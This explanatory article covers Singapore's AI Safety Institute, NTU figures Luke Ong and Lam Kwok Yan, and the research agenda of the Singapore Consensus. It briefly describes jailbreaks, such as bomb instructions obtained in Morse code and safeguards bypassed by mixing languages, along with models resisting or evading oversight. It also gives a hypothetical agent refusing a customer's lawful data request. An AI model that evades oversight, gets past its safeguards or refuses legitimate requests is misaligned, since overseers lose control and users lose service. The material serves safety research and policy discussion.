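# Nanyang Technological University, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the Singapore Consensus

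## NTU, its leading figures and Singapore's AI Safety Institute

The Singapore Consensus is a report on research priorities for AI safety. Scientists from rival countries, including China and the United States, wrote it after a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, and a second meeting in May 2026 led to a revised version. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) is the country's national body for AI safety testing and research. Nanyang Technological University (NTU), a public research university in Singapore, is connected to both. Luke Ong, one of its vice presidents, helped steer the Consensus. NTU also hosts the Digital Trust Centre (DTC), a national research centre for technologies that make digital systems trustworthy. The government designated the DTC as the Singapore AISI in 2024. The Consensus lists Lam Kwok Yan, who directs the centre and the institute, as a contributor.

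Both the report and the institute deal mainly with general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks or which developers can adapt to them. A program that only looks for tumours in X-rays is not general-purpose AI. In *Singapore to invest S$1 billion over five years*, Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) gives the example of a drug-development system that both reads research papers and analyses proteins.

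### What the institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain launched the first at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to form a network of these institutes. By then, according to the UK government, the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes.

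A regulator can set binding rules and punish those who break them, which an institute of this kind generally cannot do. University laboratories mostly choose their own questions and don't have to advise the government. A company's safety team tests its employer's products, usually with much fuller access than outsiders have, but it answers to people who want to sell those products.

Singapore's institute spans these categories. It is based at a university, and the agency with overall responsibility for it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), regulates telecommunications and the media. The institute itself does research. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four areas for it: methods for testing and evaluating models, safe design and deployment, "content assurance" (reducing the risks of AI-generated material), and governance. Its role in policy is to give scientific advice.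 The list does not include any power to license a model or keep one off the market.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page describes the division of labour most clearly. IMDA develops baseline policy and deals with foreign governments and their institutes. The DTC leads research, and the two share the technical work. Officials use the name "AI Safety Institute" loosely, sometimes for the DTC itself and sometimes for its partnership with IMDA, while the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page describes the centre as "housing" the institute. These differences are harmless for most purposes, but they matter to anyone trying to work out who has promised what, because several bodies sign agreements on AI safety in Singapore.

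Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, signed the November 2024 agreement between their governments. According to a statement from Teo's ministry (MDDI), *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), the agreement commits the two countries' institutes to cooperate on research, international standards and information sharing, and to develop tests jointly. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* likewise distinguishes the regulatory agencies, IMDA and the British technology department, from the designated institutes.

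Agreements with companies followed in 2026. On 12 June Singapore and Microsoft agreed to explore ways of testing frontier models, the most capable AI models. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported the news in the context of worldwide concern about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. TechNode Global reported that the institute would work with IMDA and Microsoft on a framework for trusted access to frontier models. The agreement also covers research on AI agents, which plan and act over several steps with little human oversight, and on safety across languages.

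Anthropic's agreement, dated 14 October, is with the ministry. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that the company pledged technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. NTU itself signed only the agreement with Google. Xinhua's *NTU Singapore, Google deepen AI collaboration* (2026) lists AI safety as one of four areas in a memorandum of 30 October, alongside the use of AI across the campus, language models for the region and scientific research. Xinhua describes plans for training, language data and a secure research environment on Google's cloud, but gives no details on safety.

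### Designation and money

Teo announced the DTC on 1 June 2022, before it took on its safety role. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) put the investment at S$50 million, from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the government's research funder. The money was for "trust technologies", including privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing it, and technologies that check and explain how an AI system performs. The centre was to fund research at universities and institutes, help companies turn the results into products, give businesses a place to experiment with sharing data, and train 100 specialists.

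The grant began on 1 October 2022. In a message on the centre's website, Lam dates the launch to 1 November 2022 and describes the S$50 million as a five-year investment, which would run until autumn 2027. The centre was designated the AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, the date given in both NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) and IMDA's factsheet (2024). The British government had counted Singapore's institute among the existing ones a day earlier.

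The S$50 million is not a budget for the Singapore AISI. The funders announced it almost two years before the institute existed, for a programme in which AI was one of several subjects. The institute's website lists the same figure as the DTC's funding and gives no separate sum for safety work, so any comparison with the budgets of other countries' institutes would be unreliable.

In August 2026 Jesmine Ong, a writer for the university, reported a gift of €2 million (S$2.9 million) from the Nemetschek Innovation Foundation in *Building resilient cities with safe AI* (2026). It pays for eight doctoral scholarships in a DTC programme on safe AI in construction, with Lam as lead investigator. One project will write benchmarks and rules for AI agents that coordinate design, cost and scheduling on a building site. Others concern carbon emissions and urban heat, which have little to do with the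 safety of frontier models. In January 2026 the government committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030, with responsible AI and general-purpose AI among the priorities for new centres of excellence. The DTC may or may not receive some of this money; MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) mentions neither the centre nor the institute.

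The government's reasons for this spending are economic as well as protective. The DTC's stated purpose includes strengthening Singapore's position as a trusted hub in the digital economy. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, told the scientists who had come to revise the Consensus that a company choosing a site for an AI research centre should consider whether the surroundings are "stable, trusted and well-governed".

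### Luke Ong

Ong was NTU's Vice President (Research) only from January 2023 to April 2024, though he is often described by that title. In May 2024 he became Vice President (AI and Digital Economy) and the first dean of NTU's College of Computing and Data Science, according to his biography on the *Speaker* page of Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW), so he held the newer title at the April 2025 conference. NTU's *University Leadership* page now lists Ernst Kuipers as Vice President (Research).

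Ong studied mathematics at Cambridge, took a doctorate in computer science at Imperial College London in 1988 and taught at Oxford from 1994 until 2022, when he moved to NTU. He has also been Chief Scientist of AI Singapore, responsible for its fundamental research. AI Singapore, a national programme dating from 2017, brings research institutions and companies together to do AI research, build tools and train engineers. His position there may have changed. An NTU interview of July 2026 gives his title as Deputy Executive Chairman (Applied and Translational) and does not mention the earlier one. MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026) announced that Christian Wolfrum, NTU's provost, would take over as the programme's executive chairman on 1 July.

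Ong became known for his work on a question about what programs mean. The question concerns PCF, a tiny programming language that theorists use as a test case and that contains little beyond numbers, true and false, conditionals, functions and recursion. Two pieces of PCF code are interchangeable if swapping one for the other inside a larger program never changes the result. Checking this directly would mean trying every possible larger program, so theorists wanted a model that assigns a mathematical object to each piece of code, with two pieces getting the same object exactly when they are interchangeable. Such a model is called "fully abstract".

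The standard model, which originated with the logician Dana Scott, failed because it included a function that no PCF program can compute. This function, called "parallel or", takes two inputs and returns "true" as soon as either is true, even if the computation of the other never ends. PCF evaluates inputs one at a time, so a program that starts with the endless one never finishes. Some pieces of code behave differently only when given parallel or as an input. Scott's model gave these pieces different meanings, although no PCF program could distinguish them.

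Ong and Martin Hyland, a Cambridge mathematician, solved the problem by treating computation as a dialogue between a program and its environment. The environment requests an output, the program requests an input it needs, the environment supplies it, and so on. The meaning of a program is its strategy in this game. Hyland and Ong then found rules of play that exclude parallel-or and leave behaviour that PCF can express. Roughly, a player must answer the most recent open question first and may look only at the relevant part of the conversation. Finally, they merged any strategies that no opponent could distinguish. Samson Abramsky, Radha Jagadeesan and Pasquale Malacaria independently reached a similar solution. According to an older NTU profile of Ong, the work opened up the field of game semantics. He was a joint winner of the 2017 Alonzo Church Award.

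The same profile names a paper of 2006 as one of the starting points of higher-order model checking. A model checker is an algorithm that decides whether any possible run of a system breaks a given rule. "Higher-order" programs are ones in which functions can take other functions as inputs, as most modern languages allow. Suppose the rule is that a program must never read a file after closing it, and that the program is this one:

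```
S   = open (F end)
F k = choice (close k) (read (F k))
```

Here `k` stands for whatever remains to be done. The program opens the file and starts F, which either closes the file and continues with `k`, or reads once and starts F again. Unfolding these two lines forever gives an infinite tree. Every path down the tree is a possible run, in which the program opens the file and then either reads it any finite number of times, closes it and ends, or keeps reading forever. The program obeys the rule if no "read" appears below a "close" in the tree. Testing can't check every path, because there are infinitely many. The answer is obvious for two lines of code, but not for two thousand in which functions take other functions as arguments.

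Ong's paper, *On Model-Checking Trees Generated by Higher-Order Recursion Schemes*, proved that an algorithm can always settle such questions. A recursion scheme is a set of rules like the two above. The algorithm stops with a correct yes or no for every scheme and every property expressible in the modal mu-calculus, a logic for claims involving "never", "eventually" and "infinitely often". Ong's proof did not need the restriction that earlier proofs had placed on how the rules were written.

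The worst-case running time rises steeply with the order of the scheme. F is a function of order 1 because its input is a plain tree; a function that takes order-1 functions as inputs has order 2, and so on. Ong showed that for schemes of order *n* the problem is complete for *n*-fold exponential time. This means the running time can grow like a tower of *n* exponentials, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. For an input of size 10, one exponential gives 1,024 and two give a number with 309 digits. The schemes also handle only finite kinds of data, so an engineer must first simplify a real program, and the proof then covers only the simplified version. The property must also be expressible in the logic, which is easy for "never reads a closed file" but not for "never misleads the user". This is part of the difficulty of verifying AI systems, which is one of the Consensus's research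 aims.

Ong's public remarks on AI in 2026 are more about education and business than catastrophe. In NTU's *The multiplicand matters* (2026), an interview for the university's innovation newsletter, he calls AI a multiplier of expertise: "AI amplifies capability. It does not create capability from nothing." He thinks the people who get most from it already know their field and understand the problem in front of them. Faster experiments also spread poor assumptions faster. He advises investors to ask whether a start-up's founders can explain why their method works, not just show that it works in favourable conditions. His college wants students to direct AI, criticise its output and check the results.

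He offers the multiplier as an observation, without data. Taken literally, it is too strong, because multiplying zero skill gives zero, but a beginner with a good chatbot can do some things they could not do alone. It is more plausible as a claim about judgement, because someone who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one gains less from getting answers quickly.

### Lam Kwok Yan

Lam came to AI safety from computer security. He earned his doctorate at Cambridge in 1990, taught at the University of London and the National University of Singapore, and was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2002 to 2010. SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), his profile for the Singapore Conference on AI, also lists two companies he founded. He started PrivyLink, which made security technology for government and finance, in 1997. He started TAU Express in 2018, building on a system that NTU and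 Singapore's Supreme Court had developed for finding past cases. From August 2020 he advised Interpol part-time on cybercrime and new technology. He also ran NTU's centre for privacy-preserving technologies from 2018 to 2025, and its work was close to the DTC's original brief.

He is NTU's Associate Vice President (Strategy and Partnerships) and a professor in the college where Ong is dean. The April 2025 conference profile lists him as Executive Director of both the DTC and the Singapore AISI, as does NTU's *Speakers* list for another event. IMDA still gave him the DTC title in an article last updated in March 2026.

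Lam's main argument about safety in that article, IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, is that a model can do everything "as specified" and still fall short, because safety now includes fitting the social norms of the place where people use it. His example is a request to criticise the monarchy, which is ordinary in one society and offensive in another. British newspapers regularly criticise the monarchy, while in Thailand insulting the king can bring up to fifteen years in prison. A model's answer could therefore pass the same written test in both countries but cause trouble only in Thailand.

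His own institute has used the narrower idea. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About us* page on NTU's website describes AI safety as making sure that models "function as intended and meet specifications". The two views are arguably compatible, since a developer can write local norms into the specification, but whoever writes it has to know the norms and choose among them. People within one country disagree about what is offensive, and governments sometimes call criticism offensive because it is criticism. In the article, Lam gives no rule for deciding which norms a model should respect.

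Many organisations test a model's cultural and linguistic abilities together, which Lam thinks is misleading. If a model gives a bad answer to a question in Tamil about a local custom, the tester cannot tell whether the cause was poor Tamil or missing information about the custom. Lam would first test cultural acceptability in a language the model handles well, and only then in other languages. Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI institute at the National University of Singapore, says in the same article that users can get past a model's safeguards by mixing languages within one prompt. He says the biggest obstacle to testing for such failures is a shortage of data.

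Lam also wants the field to sort AI risks into types and develop a rigorous test for each, starting with exploratory trials and becoming systematic once patterns of failure emerge. He thinks there is little time to do this because the gap between academic research and real-world use has shrunk from a decade to a few years, so risks appear before anyone understands them. He argues that Singapore is a good place for the work, partly because "most people consider us a neutral, trusted partner". Lam would be expected to say this as the head of a national institute, especially in an article by the agency that helps to fund it. It would be better evidence if scientists from rival states came to Singapore and agreed on a text.

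## How the Singapore Consensus was reached and what agreement it records

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including scientists from rival states, met in Singapore for the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE). It was the second Singapore Conference on AI. The first, in December 2023, produced 12 questions about the future of AI, many of them on safety and governance. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), Teo told the participants that the aim this time was a roadmap for research.

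### From draft to published report

The participants started from a draft by an Expert Planning Committee of eight. Its members were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Max Tegmark of MIT; Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Ong. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI capabilities and risks that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. It also drew on research agendas already published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British institute and several academic groups, so much of the agreement existed before the participants met.

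Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA, so the host government helped decide the wording. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives its publication date as 8 May, twelve days after the meeting, which left time to correct and extend a list of topics but hardly enough to settle a scientific dispute.

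The list of contributors includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It also includes people from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, the EU's AI Office, and non-profit organisations that test models or campaign for stricter controls. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, research laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, but none came from a large commercial developer.

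Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined the list at the second ISE in May 2026. The committee, now called the Steering Committee, kept its eight original members and added six. Three of the new members work for Chinese organisations: Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The other three are Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore, Lee Wan Sie of IMDA and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The table compares the two versions as described in the 2025 report and in the revision by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

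| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Committee's stated role | Designed the consultation draft | Received the draft for comment |
| Publication | May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Large Chinese commercial developers | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |

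The second meeting ran from 17 to 19 May, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026). The revision appeared about two months later, compared with twelve days for the first version, and came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

Neither list of contributors gives an affiliation with a US federal agency. The Chinese contributors are harder to classify, because China's universities and research academies belong to the state, and in 2026 two contributors came from a think tank under the country's industry ministry. But most of the people who met were researchers and company staff, who already read and cite one another's papers even if their governments are rivals.

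### Ong's part, and NTU's

Ong sat on both committees, which is the basis for saying he helped steer the Consensus. He shares the credit for the 2025 draft with seven others, and Teo thanked all eight for shaping the programme. For 2026, his only recorded role was on the committee that received the draft. He was not a writing coordinator in either year.

Neither version identifies any passage as Ong's. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists him third only because the committee members appear in alphabetical order. The report recommends work on formal verification, the field to which Ong's model checking belongs, but the committee had other advocates for the subject. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had co-written a 2024 paper calling for AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, so the recommendation is not evidence that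 Ong put it there.

NTU's other contributor in 2025 was Yong Kiam Tan. Lam was listed that year under the Singapore AISI rather than NTU, and he is not on the 2026 list. The 2026 list includes Tan, under both NTU and the government research agency A*STAR, and Lu Wei of NTU.

### What the contributors agreed on

The consensus is that a certain set of technical problems in the safety of general-purpose AI deserves research. The committee and the writers reached this judgement after comments from the participants. Song and colleagues describe the text as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They report no vote and no rule for how many objections would have kept a topic off the list. Contributors to the 2025 version gave their views as individuals, so their participation does not commit their institutions, such as OpenAI or Tsinghua, to anything.

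Both versions exclude research on AI policy. Their scope includes methods for detecting AI-generated video, for example, but not whether the law should require companies to use them. The 2025 version still calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient, and the 2026 version goes further, warning that market incentives alone had failed to prevent some incidents that researchers had long known how to avoid.

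The contributors did not agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. According to the report, some experts consider loss of control implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so severe.

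People can disagree this much and still endorse the same research. A scientist who puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in three may both want a better test of whether models can evade oversight, though the first expects reassuring results and the second expects bad news. They would probably disagree over how to divide a budget between that test and, say, research on deepfakes.

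Neither version of the Consensus ranks its priorities by importance, although the organisers had wanted some ordering. Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal of the 2025 meeting. The 2025 report groups its topics by the stage at which they apply, from assessing risks to monitoring a finished system.

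In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues identify three concerns as critical after the events of the previous year: growing misuse, the safety of open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), and models that resist or undermine oversight. They don't rank these concerns, and each covers several research programmes. They report "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" but also acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the objectives. The two statements are compatible if "priority" means a topic that belongs on the list. That kind of agreement would give limited help to a funder who has to choose between projects.

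No state signed the Consensus, and it creates no obligations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from "collaboration", in which they pursue the goals together. A ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU in Seoul in 2024 was coordination, while a joint test of an OpenAI model by the American and British institutes was collaboration. Writing the Consensus was collaboration, but it recommends coordination, since each laboratory can take up the topics by itself or ignore them.

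The Consensus also commits no money. At the 2026 meeting Teo spoke of "offers of funding" for projects the Consensus had prioritised, but did not name a funder or an amount.

### The argument that rivals should share

Song and colleagues also argue that competitors have two reasons to cooperate. First, no company or country benefits when AI causes an accident or helps a malicious user, because the damage affects everyone. Second, some safety results give little competitive advantage. They conclude that rivals gain by sharing those results, which they call "areas of mutual interest". They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues supported the first premise by adding that a few notorious incidents, wherever they happen, can put people off the technology worldwide.

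As stated, the first premise is too strong. If one company's chatbot harms a user, its customers may switch to a competitor. A government may be pleased when hackers cripple an adversary's power grid. The argument can still work with the weaker premise that, for some kinds of incident, each competitor would lose more from the damage than it would gain from a rival's misfortune. This is easy to believe of an engineered pandemic, but much harder of bad financial advice from a chatbot.

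Sharing results can be worthwhile even if a rival takes them and gives nothing back. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident or on a rogue officer's orders, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

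Whether the second premise holds depends on the type of research, and this is the main subject of the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. They identify four risks in working with a rival. The research may make AI more capable in general, or it may help the rival catch up. It may reveal secrets unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a country's infrastructure. A dishonest partner may also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

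They then assess four areas of work against these risks and find two fairly safe. The first is research on ways to verify claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. These checks can be limited to facts the developer has already declared, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph one another's territory from aircraft, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The second is writing shared protocols, which mostly put into words what all sides already know. Shared infrastructure and evaluations are riskier, because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train more powerful models, and a realistic test of a model's hacking skills may draw on secret knowledge.

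Both versions of the Consensus cite this paper for the claim that cooperation can work for certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The claim about evaluations needs the most caution, since Bucknall and colleagues rated them as one of the two more difficult areas, though they did not advise against cooperating on them. They also left the benefits of cooperation in each area for later work, so their paper supports the second premise much more than the first. The paper is not an independent source, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann, one of the Consensus's writers, co-wrote it, and Bucknall contributed to the 2026 version of the Consensus.

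The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because in AI the same technique often improves both safety and performance. A report on a faulty cabin door, by contrast, does not help a competitor build a faster plane. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers and also makes it a better product.

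Methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities are an even harder case. A model may fail a task when asked plainly but succeed with the right prompt or tools, so testers look for techniques that bring out its best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once such a technique. Bucknall and colleagues note that it greatly improved results on many tasks and that developers later built it into some products. A technique for revealing dangerous capabilities may therefore also help a rival improve its own model or help a terrorist use those capabilities.

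Song and colleagues deal with this by separating the finding from the method. A company that discovers its new model could help criminals has reason to warn others, but techniques for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The distinction is sensible, but a competitor that receives the warning without the method may test its own model less skilfully, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it is safe. It also cannot easily tell a sincere warning from an attempt to slow it down. In the corresponding passage of the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues call better evaluation of dangerous capabilities an area of shared global interest and leave out the earlier caution. Their summary makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, but that would not cover a dangerous technique that nobody owns.

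Competition law creates a separate problem, and in September 2026 the Associated Press reported an antitrust suit over AI companies' statements about slowing development. Most of what the Consensus recommends seems unlikely to raise this problem. For example, a company can warn a competitor about a flaw while both remain free to sell what they like. But an agreement to release products later restricts what customers can buy, and antitrust law exists to prevent that sort of restriction.

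The Consensus's first example of an area of mutual interest is the risk threshold, a level of danger at which a developer has to act, perhaps by adding safeguards or holding the model back. If competitors adopt the same threshold and the same response, they have in effect agreed on when not to sell. Such an agreement may leave all of them better off, but it could still be illegal.

### Reactions

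Some of the warmest praise for the Consensus came from the hosts. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls it "a significant international milestone" and recommends it to governments as a research roadmap and a common language. The writers identify themselves as representatives of IMDA, which helped to write the Consensus.

Governments responded more cautiously. Officials from 18 countries and international organisations discussed the report behind closed doors on 28 May 2025. According to Teo's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), they acknowledged it as an important document for future conversations. This is much less than adopting its recommendations. Teo chaired the meeting, and the summary does not name the participants.

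The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025), a news report from outside Singapore, emphasised that the Consensus focuses more on oversight than on developing new models. In February 2026, while introducing a question to Minister Josephine Teo, Lee Tiedrich cited the Consensus as one sign that Singapore had been "at the forefront of AI governance" (transcript in Teo's *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). Tiedrich is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, on which the Consensus builds.

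The 2026 Singapore Consensus acknowledges that it was written in English, that its contributors came from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and so have little part in the conversation. Teo raised a similar concern at the May 2026 meeting, where she asked AI researchers and companies to include smaller countries as more than consumers of other people's technology. She also announced that the UN Development Programme, which attended, was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Participation has risen only from 11 countries to 13, so broadening it will probably take time.

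### Singapore's proposals of autumn 2026

Singapore's diplomacy on AI went further on 26 September, when Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty, like the UN's climate convention, that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves details for later. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Balakrishnan also suggested an international body to set common technical standards, citing the UN agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. His wording was softer than the headline, since he asked states to consider a convention and did not present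 a text.

That same week Singapore, the EU and more than 20 other countries had signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding government oversight of frontier models. When the signatories met online on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then find a secure way to exchange it, and consider a wider system only after seeing what worked. Wong pointed out that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also encounter serious failures and near misses. Existing rules may not require anyone to report near misses, even though others could learn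 from them.

Little connects the convention with the Consensus. Both reflect a belief that AI risks cross borders, as do most international statements on the subject. The Consensus also leaves out policy research, which makes it an unlikely source for a treaty.

The case for the incident pilot is stronger. In the 2026 version, published three months before Wong spoke, Bengio and colleagues call shared incident reporting an area of mutual interest and compare it with the way aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Wong also took aviation as his model. But the idea was already circulating. Bucknall and colleagues had recommended a common definition of an AI incident before the first Consensus appeared, and the officials at Teo's roundtable in May 2025 discussed both incident reporting and the Consensus. CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) also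 reported Teo making the aviation comparison six weeks before Wong's speech.

Officials from IMDA and Teo's ministry contributed to both versions of the Consensus, and IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing. They may have taken the idea of shared reporting from the scientists into government, or brought a government interest into the scientists' report. Wong does not credit the Consensus in the remarks AsiaOne quotes, nor does Balakrishnan in those Garekar quotes.

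## The research the Singapore Consensus asks for

Both versions of the Consensus organise their topics around defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause harm by itself. A developer might train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, put a filter in front of it and watch accounts for suspicious patterns, while companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. If each of the four layers misses one attack in ten, and they fail independently, one attack in ten thousand gets past them all. But layers often share weaknesses. A user who disguises a question in code may fool both the chatbot and the filter, so a developer who assumes the layers fail independently will overestimate the protection.

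### The four areas

In 2025 Song and colleagues sorted the research into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers methods for building a safe system before release, and control means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. The 2026 version adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and respond to AI failures and misuse that were not prevented. Resilience had been a single paragraph at the end of the 2025 chapter on control. The contributors gave it its own chapter because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased, which they took to mean that prevention alone was not enough. They also moved tools for tracing AI-generated content and AI models into the new area.

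A central problem in risk assessment is showing that a model cannot do something dangerous. Testers need only one successful request to show that a model gives bomb-making instructions, but even a thousand refusals don't rule out that a different request would work. Song and colleagues cite a model that consistently gave such instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. Some testers now study versions of a model without its trained refusals, which brings them closer to the worst case. The 2026 contributors still conclude that no established method can estimate that worst case with high confidence.

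In development, researchers want to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models. Machine unlearning trains a model to lose a capability, but anyone who downloads the model can train it again. In 2025, a few dozen steps of extra training were often enough to undo a model's safeguards. By 2026, the best unlearning methods could resist several hundred steps, which is still a short training run. Leaving dangerous text out of the original training data works better. In one experiment, this made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning hazardous biology as methods applied after the main training did. But nobody yet knows which capabilities this works for, and filtering text in every language on the internet is expensive and error-prone.

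Control becomes difficult when a system is more capable than the people or programs overseeing it. Developers hope that weaker, more trusted AI systems can help with oversight, but nobody has verified that these overseers are trustworthy. Song and colleagues also cite Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which holds that a controller must generally be at least as complex as what it controls to guarantee safety. The law casts doubt on plans that rely on weaker overseers.

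Resilience research includes work on repairing software faster, now that AI finds flaws quickly. Each repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a case from October 2026. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned public Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. Faster updates would shorten the delay between a fix becoming public and reaching users, but a hospital, for example, cannot always restart its systems on the day a fix arrives.

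### A filter on the boundary

Song and colleagues illustrate the overlap between areas with a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If "the system" means the language model alone, the filter stands outside a finished system and intervenes in its use, which is control. If the system is the whole chatbot, building the filter is part of building the system, which is development. The glossary in both versions favours development, since it defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components and gives content filters as an example. (The area numbers in the caption to the 2025 diagram do not fit the definitions and look like a slip.)

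The choice affects what a safety claim means. A company may truthfully report that its chatbot refuses to discuss biological weapons, even if only a filter stops the model from doing so. If the company then publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. People could learn little from the chatbot's test results about the model they had downloaded.

### Specification, validation and verification

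For development, the Consensus borrows three terms from safety engineering. Specification means stating what a system should do, such as a rule that an AI agent handling a company's customer records must "never send personal data outside the company". Validation means checking that the specification asks for the right thing, and verification means checking that the system meets it.

The rule is too vague to check because it is unclear whether a postcode is personal data or whether a contractor is inside the company. The company might settle on a stricter rule that no message to an address outside its network may contain anything from the customer database. This is a specification, and the company can verify the agent against it by sending thousands of requests, some of them from testers posing as managers or police officers. Suppose the agent sends no forbidden messages in these tests.

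Then a customer writes to ask what data the company holds about her. She is outside the company and her record is in the database, so the agent follows the rule and refuses. This fails the customer, and the company may also have broken the law, since people in Singapore and the EU generally have a right to see such data. More tests of whether the agent obeys the rule would not reveal the problem, because the rule itself is wrong. Validation could, for example if the company asked customers and lawyers what the agent should do.

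The company can make an exception for people who request their own data, but then a fraudster can pretend to be the customer. The specification therefore has to define how the agent checks someone's identity, and the company has to verify that too. The rule may also permit things it should forbid. The agent could tell an outsider about "the dentist on Mill Road who missed three payments" without copying any database entry. Song and colleagues want systematic ways to find such loopholes, including attacks on the specification. They also acknowledge that people will disagree about how AI should behave, and suggest that developers look for something like voting, which many people accept even when they lose.

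### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification uses mathematical proofs to show that a system meets its specification in all cases, whereas tests cover only a sample. According to Song and colleagues, it gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The company in the example could put a small program between its agent and the internet and prove that the program never lets a database entry through to an outside address. The proof would assume that the list of inside addresses is correct and that every message passes through the program. If the agent can also upload files to a public folder, the data can still leak even though the proof is valid.

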